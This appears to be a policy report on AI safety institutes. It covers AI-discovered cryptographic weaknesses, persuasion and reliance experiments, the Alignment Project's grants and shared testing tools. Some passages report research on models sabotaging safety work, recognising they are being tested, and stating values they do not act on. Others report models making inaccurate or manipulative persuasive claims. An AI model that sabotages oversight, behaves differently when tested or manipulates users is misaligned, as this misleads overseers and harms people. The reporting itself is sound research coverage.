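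Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The companies are withholding their methods, and say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers.

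Three days earlier the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to move to the newer standards faster. It cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government, according to *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Hale, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office also said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of a White House task force on AI, gave the official response to the companies' statement. By October that task force was already shaping the government's relationship with developers, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

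The companies have not said which office they told first, and they didn't mention CAISI in their statement, though CAISI may have been involved privately. The NSA was a reasonable place to take this kind of discovery because it employs many codebreakers who can check the mathematics, and it sets the encryption rules for the government's most sensitive systems.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it collects intelligence by breaking other people's encryption. In 2013 NIST advised people to stop using one of its standard random number generators, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested the NSA had deliberately weakened it. There is no sign that the NSA tried to keep the 2026 weaknesses for its own use, and it called publicly for faster upgrades. Still, a civilian body with an interest in fixing flaws should be part of the discussion from the start.

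Another reason CAISI needs to know about such discoveries is that any assessment of a model's cyber risk should include its ability to find new weaknesses in widely used encryption. The NSA could tell CAISI that a model had found a weakness while keeping the weakness secret. Without that information, CAISI might publish or share an evaluation that seriously underestimates the model.

The US also briefed Britain's NCSC, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Ten weeks before the companies' announcement, the White House was asking developers to keep new models from AISI. British and American intelligence agencies have shared secrets since the 1940s, and their relationship seems stronger than the one between the two countries' AI institutes.

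Anthropic has, however, published less urgent findings. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so outside cryptographers could study the work at little risk to the public. Developers seem likely to publish harmless findings and take the rest to security agencies, while institutes hear mostly about how models behave and where their safeguards are weak.

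### The costs of secrecy

One drawback of keeping details of a threat secret is that vague warnings are hard to act on and easy to exaggerate. Because neither the companies nor the government named the standards affected in the cryptography announcement, people online soon speculated that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026). Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Withholding the details was probably still right, since they could help attackers before organisations had upgraded.

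Outsiders also can't check a secret result. If an agency reports that a model gives no meaningful help with a chemical weapon, a university can't repeat the test or look for flaws in the questions. The Federation of American Scientists warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs purely on "institutional faith", and the public would need the same kind of faith to accept a secret verdict on a model. Cleared reviewers from outside the agency could help. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances, has long reviewed secret work for the US government. An institute could also publish the size of each study, the type of participants and the standard for a pass, and keep only the questions and answers classified.

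Clearances also narrow the choice of staff. The AI Security Institute prefers candidates eligible for a clearance that typically requires two years' residence in the UK, and some of its staff may need a higher one that requires about five. A talented researcher who has just arrived from abroad may have to wait years to work on the most sensitive tests. Institutes can reduce the problem by having a small cleared team write specifications for everyone else.

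A focus on security can also crowd out other risks. The agencies that deal with weapons and cyberattacks are powerful, with their own budgets and access to ministers, and an institute that depends on them for information will find it hard to turn down their requests. Supporters of the focus can reply that the same expertise is useful for other risks, as AISI found when planning its team on AI agents that escape human control. But security agencies have much less to offer on whether people become too reliant on chatbots or change their political views after talking to one. An institute has to deliberately set aside staff for those subjects, because intelligence agencies are unlikely to ask for the results.

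## Why do institutes run large experiments on persuasion and reliance?

AISI studies whether chatbots can change people's political opinions and what happens when people rely on chatbots for advice, companionship or information. These experiments need thousands of participants because one conversation usually has a small effect compared with how much people's opinions already differ.

### How many people does an experiment need?

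Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can shift opinion of a policy by 2 points on a 100-point scale. They randomly assign some people to talk to the chatbot, and compare their average opinion with that of a control group. People's answers vary widely, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point effect (known as 80% power), and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of people they need in each group is

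2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 2² ≈ 2,450

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula divides by the square of the effect size, so detecting a 1-point shift would take four times as many people, or about 9,800 in each group. An experiment that compared 19 models with one control group would need 49,000 people to detect 2-point shifts.

Researchers need fewer participants if they ask for people's opinions before the conversation as well as after it. If the two answers correlate at 0.8, for example, each group needs only about 880 people. AISI does this in its persuasion experiments, but it also compares several methods of persuasion, so the largest experiment still needed tens of thousands of participants.

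### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published AISI's largest persuasion study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in *Science* in December 2025. Its three experiments used 19 language models and a politically balanced set of 707 issues, and collected 76,977 sets of responses from adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement, talked for about nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated the statement again.

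In a typical set-up, the models moved opinion by about 9 points relative to a control group. For two of the models, conversation was 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

The table shows how much various changes added to a model's effect.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
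| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of one from August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference in persuasiveness between them probably comes from the training OpenAI did after the model had learned to predict text. That difference was larger than the gain predicted from using a hundred times as much computing power. The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. Using it to pick the best reply made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign or foreign government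 could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without access to the largest models, and a developer's safeguards would not stop it.

The small effect of personal information is reassuring, since many people had feared that AI would persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. It also shows why the study had to be so large. Researchers using the simple method above would need about 53,000 people in each group to detect the study's exact estimate of 0.43 points.

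The most persuasive models were also less accurate. The researchers used AI to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of the ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

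The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more, and a model that makes many claims quickly may make more mistakes.

Telling a model to be accurate can make it less persuasive when it argues for something false. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model. The models could increase belief in the theory as well as reduce it, but they were much less able to promote it when told to use only accurate information. A developer could probably add this instruction without making a model much less persuasive when it argues for something true.

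### AI against champion debaters

A 9-point shift is hard to interpret without knowing what a skilled person could achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares six AI models with several groups of people, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten UK policies in a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

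| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 |
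| AI models | 6 | Instructions to use facts and evidence | About 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues themselves, and the best persuaders could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they could see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their results was small enough to be due to chance.

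Speed appears to explain most of the AI models' advantage. The models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

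The fourth experiment tested whether AI could get people to give away money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

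This is good evidence that AI is better than skilled people at persuading strangers by text, but weaker evidence about other situations. Canvassers usually meet people face to face, and typing takes away some of their strengths. Friends, doctors or experienced salespeople might also do better than the human persuaders in the study. And someone who gives away 21 pence of a bonus they have just received might not give £20 of their own money.

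### Do people follow a chatbot's advice?

People can also come to rely on a chatbot when no one is using it to persuade them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% of all participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

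By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot had often given advice about hobbies. People were not much more cautious when the advice was more consequential, and more than 60% followed even the highest-stakes advice. Giving the chatbot personal information increased the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

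The advice did not make people's lives measurably better. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, and at the follow-up the two groups did not differ. The study relied on people to report whether they had followed the advice, and some may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it.

Harmful advice was rare. A separate model checked every reply and replaced any that seemed dangerous before the participant saw it. A later review found that 0.09% of replies were potentially harmful, and that without the filter 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. That is under 1% of participants, but a similar rate among hundreds of millions of users would affect millions of people. The study provides little evidence about people in a mental health crisis, or those who talk to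 a chatbot for hours every day.

### Do people become attached?

AISI and the University of Oxford studied longer chatbot use in Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). In the main trial, 2,028 participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

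The researchers wanted to vary how friendly the chatbot was without changing anything else. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that made it act as if it wanted a relationship, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings or showing a personal interest in the user. By adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern, they made five versions that ranged from cold and formal to extremely warm.

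At first, participants found the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. After 20 conversations, the difference had fallen to 4 points. But people with warmer chatbots felt about 6 points sadder when the conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in the future. The effects were strongest for a moderately warm chatbot, and the researchers estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that level.

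The researchers also looked for people who liked the chatbot less over time but grew sadder about parting from it. About 23% of participants fit this pattern, which the researchers regard as an early sign of dependence. For every 23 people who used a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one, about one more person showed the pattern.

Using a warm chatbot rather than a cold one for four weeks made no measurable difference to loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing. This result can't show whether using any chatbot is better than using none. The researchers also compared daily users with people who had only one conversation, but that comparison is weaker because they had not assigned people to those groups at random.

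These results suggest a problem with how companies train chatbots. Developers often ask people which of two replies they prefer, usually after a short exchange. A warm reply is likely to win that comparison, even though its appeal fades over a month while attachment grows. A developer would need an experiment lasting several weeks to notice this.

### Do chatbots misinform voters?

AISI also studied chatbots as a source of political information in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). In a survey of 2,499 people just after the UK's July 2024 election, 32% of chatbot users said they had used one to research politics or current affairs. The researchers estimate that this group was about 13% of eligible voters.

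They then ran experiments with 2,858 people. In the main one, participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. Both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. Chatbot users took about two minutes less, out of roughly 20.

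UK AISI notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that this remained true when the researchers told the chatbot to be persuasive. That seems to conflict with the study in Science, but participants in that study faced a chatbot arguing for one policy, while AISI's were researching a topic for themselves. People may be harder to influence when they choose the questions. AISI's experiments used models from 2024, most of which could not search the web, so it would need to repeat the experiments to know how today's chatbots compare.

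### Why should a government do this?

None of these experiments required legal powers or classified information. The case for AISI running them depends on its funding, access to models, independence, and connection to policymakers.

Money is the strongest of these reasons. *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?* (Hackenburg, 2026) describes a research programme lasting several years, with more than 100,000 participants. AISI pays about £12 an hour in some of these studies. At that rate, 77,000 sessions of 20 minutes each would cost roughly £300,000, not counting staff, software or running the models. A university could fund one study of that size, but would find it harder to fund one every year. Steady funding also lets researchers reuse what they have built. For example, AISI staff led development of the software that matched participants with debaters in real time, and the researchers later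 used it for canvassers.

Special access to models has mattered less than one might expect. The Science study used closed models much as any customer could, and the attachment study used Llama, an open-weight model. It may become more important as developers add safeguards. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. An institute could ask the developer for a version that doesn't refuse, as it already does for cyber tests. It could also ask for records of how long people use chatbots and whether they come back, which would be much better evidence of reliance than a survey.

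AISI's independence is most useful in research on attachment. Developers earn money when people keep using their products, so they have little reason to publicise a finding that a friendlier chatbot makes people sadder to leave but no happier. But university researchers are independent too, and AISI sometimes works with the companies. The study of political information had a co-author who worked at Anthropic, whose model was among those tested.

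Another co-author worked in the UK government's AI Policy Directorate, so at least one policy official knew the results in detail from the start. A university team would usually have to publish its paper and hope the right official read it. It is unclear whether any of these experiments has changed a policy yet.

### What universities have done

Universities also run large experiments of this kind. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI using 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Claude models were the most persuasive.

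AISI's persuasion experiments had not shown what happens when a chatbot tries to influence people secretly over a long period. Another university study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), tested this with 3,160 participants. Some used a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up. Others had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly.

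Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On the 100-point scale used earlier, those would be shifts of about 1 and 9 points. The margin of error for the secret persuasion runs from zero to about twice the estimate, so the true effect could be zero. The effect did not clearly grow over the eight weeks.

This is important evidence against assuming that a persuasive chatbot will gradually change its users' views. People probably gave the secret persuader few chances to argue, because most everyday questions have nothing to do with basic income. AISI's experiments measure how persuasive AI can be when someone agrees to discuss a political issue with it. The eight-week study is closer to what would happen if a company or government secretly altered a popular chatbot.

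Government and university research are also not clearly separate in practice. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes the Science paper as a joint study by AISI and the Oxford Internet Institute, with other authors from the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. Several AISI researchers also hold posts at Oxford. Without AISI, many of the same people would probably have studied persuasion, but with fewer participants and models.

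AISI therefore adds most when an experiment is too long or expensive for a normal grant, or needs something developers won't give a university. A year-long study of reliance on several companies' chatbots, using the companies' own records, would meet both conditions. AISI would add less by running another survey that ranks public models by persuasiveness, because a normal grant could fund it and it needs no special access from developers.

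### Would the results hold outside an experiment?

Most participants in these studies signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They may be more patient or more interested in the topic than other people, and they had a reason to read what the chatbot wrote. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most persuasion research forces people to see the message and ignores whether they think it is legitimate for AI to contact them. Outside a study, a voter who resents a text from a campaign's chatbot can delete it.

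The researchers have partial answers. In the Science study, people could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. In the study with debaters, the AI models had a clear advantage in 45 of the 49 participant groups examined, and also in people's first sessions. Random assignment makes comparisons between AI and human persuaders fair even if the participants are unusual. But it can't show how many people would choose to have the conversation, as both teams acknowledge.

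Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models. Simon (2026) argues more mildly in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that turning AI's persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. The absence of a visible effect is evidence against AI transforming elections, but it is weaker evidence against small effects. Researchers need thousands of people to detect a 2-point shift even in a controlled experiment, and many other things change voters' minds during an election.

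The effects also fade. In the Science study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the debating study, 2,782 participants answered follow-up questions about policies in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

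An effect that lasts a few weeks could still matter just before an election, and a scam has to work only once. Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that people who had only said what the researchers wanted to hear would be unlikely to give the same answers months later. Repeated conversations might make the effect last longer. The eight-week study found no sign of this for secret persuasion, and nobody has run a similar test of repeated open arguments.

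### Is it ethical?

Researchers who study persuasion try to change people's opinions, and some of those changes last. In the debating study, the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In the Science study, about one in five of the models' factual claims was inaccurate. The attachment study risked making participants dependent on a chatbot. If its five groups were equal in size, about 800 people used one of the warmer chatbots, and roughly 35 of them developed the possible signs of dependence because of it.

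Everyone in these two persuasion studies and the attachment study had agreed to take part. University ethics committees and a separate board at AISI approved the persuasion studies, and the attachment researchers monitored participants' welfare throughout. In the advice study, participants knew they were talking to an AI, and everyone received information about mental health support.

University of Zurich researchers used AI to join Reddit discussions with users who did not know they were part of a study. According to Dataconomy, the team defended the experiment as low-risk, carefully reviewed, and useful for protecting communities against malicious AI. Moderators and many users disagreed, and critics argued that earlier research had produced similar findings without experimenting on people who hadn't agreed to it. Asking for consent makes an experiment less realistic, because people who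 know they are in a study may pay more attention. A government institute should still ask for it, since it needs the public's trust more than a single university team does.

Even if participants consent, it is still an open question whether a government should do this research. A state that learns which messages, models and training methods change its citizens' minds could use them to win support for its own policies. This worry is more reasonable because AISI is part of a ministry, although its close connection to policy also makes its research useful.

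AISI's best defence is that it publishes its findings. The Science study covered issues from both left and right, and anyone can read which methods worked. Opposition parties, journalists and developers can use the results to recognise AI persuasion or design protections against it. Campaigns and foreign governments could do this research privately, and the public would learn nothing from it. The British government was studying how to influence people's behaviour long before chatbots, most famously through the "nudge unit" it set up in 2010 to encourage people to do things such as pay their taxes on time.

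Publication is only a partial defence, because AISI withholds the most useful material. Under its policy, researchers can't share most of the transcripts from the debating study. The transcripts often contain personal information, and together with the record of how much each person's opinion changed, they could help someone train a more persuasive model. These are both good reasons, but the policy leaves a government body with unusually valuable data on how to persuade British people, and outsiders can't see most of it.

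Publishing the transcripts would create the danger that AISI is trying to avoid. The government could instead bar every other part of the state from using the transcripts, or any model trained on them, for its own communications. An outside committee with the power to stop experiments could check that officials follow the rule. These safeguards would cost very little, and would be most valuable under a future government more tempted to use the research on its own voters.

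## What does an institute gain by funding outside researchers?

AISI pays outside researchers to work on problems it thinks are important, mostly through a fund called the Alignment Project. Grants let an institute get work from people it could never hire, and its money can attract more from companies and charities. But choosing and supervising good projects takes up its own researchers' time.

### The Alignment Project

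UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the total had grown to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several charities, the Australian and Canadian institutes, and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

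The fund supports research on how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and on how to build systems that don't try. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and most projects last between six months and two years. Recipients can also get cloud computing credits and regular advice from an AISI researcher. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes the computing budget as "substantial" but gives no figure. Companies can apply too, but instead of a grant they may receive investment in exchange for shares.

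The projects vary widely:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives people or pursues hidden aims.
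- Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. They are applying the same methods to AI systems, which differ from people in that a designer can make them forget something on purpose.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a more predictable way to train models. Today's methods produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions the training will reach. The results of the new method should follow a known probability distribution.
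- The ELLIS Institute, a German research centre, is studying whether models can tell when someone is testing them. Its grant pays for five researchers to work full time for two years.

### AISI's smaller grants

AISI's first grant scheme funded 20 projects on systemic safety, which means making society more resilient to the effects of AI. C2D3's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* describes the awards as £200,000 for 12 months, offered jointly with two parts of UKRI. A team at the University of Leeds studied how AI agents cooperate in telecoms networks. Another project looked at the privacy risks of models that can work out where a photograph was taken.

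In March 2025 AISI opened the Challenge Fund, worth £5 million according to Grants Online Local's *New £5 Million Fund for Research on AI Security (UK / Worldwide)*. It offered universities and nonprofits grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research on subjects such as misuse and human oversight of AI. In *Grants*, UK AISI asks applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This condition is sensible, but applicants have an obvious incentive to claim they meet it.

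### What Canada and the United States do

Canada's institute was designed to rely heavily on outside researchers. CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, runs the institute's programme for academics, while the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. According to UK AISI, the institute and CIFAR also back the Alignment Project. A small institute can support a wider range of research this way than it could assess alone.

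CAISI mostly works through agreements under which the government does not pay its partners. Its main tool is the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), to which US law lets a federal laboratory contribute staff, equipment and expertise, but not money. For example, CAISI developed the DualChem chemistry benchmark with Scale AI under a research agreement. NIST, its parent agency, can also buy research through ordinary federal contracts, but the announcements it lists for CAISI do not include a round of research grants.

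In March 2026 CAISI signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for analysing data without revealing it. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says they will study ways to test AI systems when the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential. With such methods, a developer could run secret government questions on its model without reading them, and the government could get the score without seeing the model's weights. Developers and governments both need this, so OpenMined has a reason to take part without a grant.

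A CRADA works best when the partner already has money and wants something only the government can provide. It is less useful for a mathematician who needs a year's salary than for a company like Microsoft, which announced a collaboration with NIST and CAISI in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026).

### What does an institute add to a grant?

A charity could also give £27 million to alignment researchers. AISI's involvement might improve the results at several stages.

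An institute that funds outside researchers starts by choosing the problems. If it also tests models, it can see which questions are holding back its own work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, and warned that the models' awareness of being tested made the results harder to trust. The ELLIS team is working on this problem.

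Most of the Alignment Project's agenda is less closely connected to testing. UK AISI's alignment researchers divided alignment into questions for different disciplines, and the institute says they deliberately focused on areas that the safety community underrates. They may have chosen well, but a charity with good advisers could have done the same.

AISI then assigns each shortlisted applicant a "research sponsor", an expert who spends three or four weeks helping to refine the proposal's methods, plan and budget. This help is most valuable to people new to the field, who may have an excellent technique but not know which alignment problems it could solve. A separate panel assesses the final version, so that sponsors don't judge projects they helped to write.

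Computing credits let academics run larger experiments. Many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and a university team may not be able to afford to test them on a large model.

AISI can also attract money from other funders. Of the £12 million added in February 2026, £5.6 million came from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that AISI already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. Finding and assessing the same projects itself would have cost OpenAI much more. But developers have other ways to fund outside research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 projects from a fund associated with the forum, which is the developers' industry body.

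Perhaps the greatest benefit is reaching researchers in fields that seldom work on AI safety. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists the questions by discipline, so that an economist or cryptographer can go straight to the relevant ones. The fund's advisers include Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who helped invent interactive proofs, which let a checker with little computing power catch a much more powerful party in a lie. People will face a similar problem when they supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

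Drawing people into a new field takes longer than one grant, and a cryptographer who has spent a year learning about alignment might go back to cryptography if the funding stops. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to run other academic grants.

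### Should AISI be a research funder?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think not, because AISI must avoid overstretching its technical staff, but they don't estimate how much time grants take. The table gives a rough idea, using the real numbers of applications and projects but invented figures for the time each one needs.

| Task | Number | Assumed time for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read first applications | 800 | 30 minutes | 400 |
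| Help shortlisted applicants | 101 | 2 days | About 1,500 |
| Advise funded projects for a year | 60 | 2 hours a month | 1,440 |

The total is about 3,350 hours, or two people working full time for a year. AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, but only a few of them know enough about alignment to do the work, so two full-time people could be a large part of that group.

In return, AISI gets far more research than two people could do. The ELLIS grant alone pays for ten years of researchers' time. Even if only a few of the other 59 projects are as productive, two years of advice would be well worth giving.

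Grants also let an institute work with people who would never join the civil service. Bergemann and Morris are unlikely to give up their professorships for a government job in London, and many of the best candidates live abroad. AISI can fund them for one project without requiring them to move or accept a civil service salary.

Some of the most useful research may also be work that companies neglect. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), written as he prepared to step down as the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving says he once thought most worthwhile safety research belonged inside the companies, but now thinks company teams explore a fairly narrow set of strategies. OpenAI partly agrees, writing that in many kinds of useful inquiry "labs do not retain a comparative advantage".

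These arguments support public funding for outside research, but a public body other than AISI could provide it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI work with ARIA on a few ambitious subjects, such as how to verify what AI systems and their owners are doing. AISI would help set the priorities and lend its technical teams. The same arrangement could work for alignment grants, with ARIA or UKRI handling the contracts and payments. This would save only some of AISI's scarce time, because its experts would still have to read the proposals and advise the researchers.

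Charitable funding has also changed. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest charitable funder, had supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, so the Alignment Project was a large addition when it began. In 2026 Irving and other members of AISI's alignment team joined researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit, to found Resolution, a much larger nonprofit for alignment research. Coefficient Giving has given Resolution a grant of up to $160 million, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. That is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project.

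Resolution plans to pass a small part of the grant to other researchers. AISI's best reason to keep funding alignment research is now that it can reach people charities are likely to miss, such as economists with no connection to the AI safety community. AISI will have to do this without some of the staff who ran the first round.

### Does developers' money compromise the fund?

OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also back it. AISI tests models from some of these companies. A developer might use its contribution to steer researchers away from subjects that could embarrass it, or AISI might avoid those subjects to keep the developer's support.

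OpenAI says its funding does not influence how the fund selects projects, and only lets the fund pay for more of the projects it approves. The fund's rules allow backers more influence than this. UK AISI's *How to apply* says that each funder may score applications by its own criteria and set different terms for its grants. Limits on publication depend on the project and the funder. A company could therefore probably decline to fund a project that criticised its products, although another backer could still support it.

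Advisers can have conflicts of interest as well. Bengio is on the fund's advisory board and founded LawZero, which received a grant. Zico Kolter, another adviser, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The advisory board guides the fund's research focus, while a separate panel assesses applications. AISI says it takes conflicts of interest into account from the first stage. These precautions are reasonable in a small field where most leading experts have some connection to a company or an applicant.

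The current arrangement is probably acceptable, because the fund would still have more than £21 million without OpenAI's contribution. AISI could reduce suspicion by publishing who paid for each project and refusing any grant terms that let a company block publication. These rules will matter more if the government accepts larger sums. *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (EconoTimes, October 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity lab.

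### What have the grants produced?

It is too early to judge the Alignment Project. AISI announced the awards in February 2026, and many of the projects will run into 2027 or 2028. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports one early result.

The paper tests alignment midtraining, a proposed way to give models good motives. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, and later on examples of how it should behave. In alignment midtraining, they add a stage in between and train the model on many documents about the principles it should follow. They hope it will then apply those principles in situations that the later examples do not cover.

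The researchers invented a world in which a model chooses ships for trading runs. They trained one model on documents about a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When they tested it on cases where the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. They then repeated the experiment with 2% of the examples changed to favour profit over the charter, and the figure fell to 13%.

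Both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so a tester who only asked the model about its values would have missed the difference. The training also carried over weakly to rules the examples did not demonstrate. In the larger of two models, midtraining raised compliance with those rules from 19% to 53%.

These experiments used an artificial task, and the researchers acknowledge that companies may do midtraining differently. Still, this is useful work for a public fund to support because it tests a method that developers might want to rely on. The result is discouraging for anyone who hoped the method would make up for flaws in later training. The paper is also some evidence that company money hasn't stopped the fund's researchers from publishing awkward findings, though one paper can't settle that.

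AISI could estimate how much difference its grants made by surveying the 41 shortlisted applicants it did not fund. This would be more informative than counting papers, because some of the funded research would have happened anyway. If most of the unfunded applicants found money elsewhere and did the work, the grants probably added little. If most dropped their projects, the fund is paying for research that nobody else would. The comparison would be imperfect, since the panel presumably chose the stronger proposals, but the survey would only need to be short.

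## Why should governments build shared testing tools and standards?

AISI gives away the software that runs many of its tests, and NIST publishes testing methods that anyone can use. This work needs no legal powers and very little secret information, so companies and nonprofits could do it too. The main reason for governments to do it is that others may not pay for it.

### The economic argument

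Suppose ten organisations test AI models, and a set of testing software that costs £1 million to build would save each of them £200,000. Together they would save £2 million, but any one of them that built it alone would lose £800,000, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to build it. Economists call this a public good problem, because one organisation's use of the software doesn't leave less for the others, and once the code is public it is hard to stop others from using it without paying.

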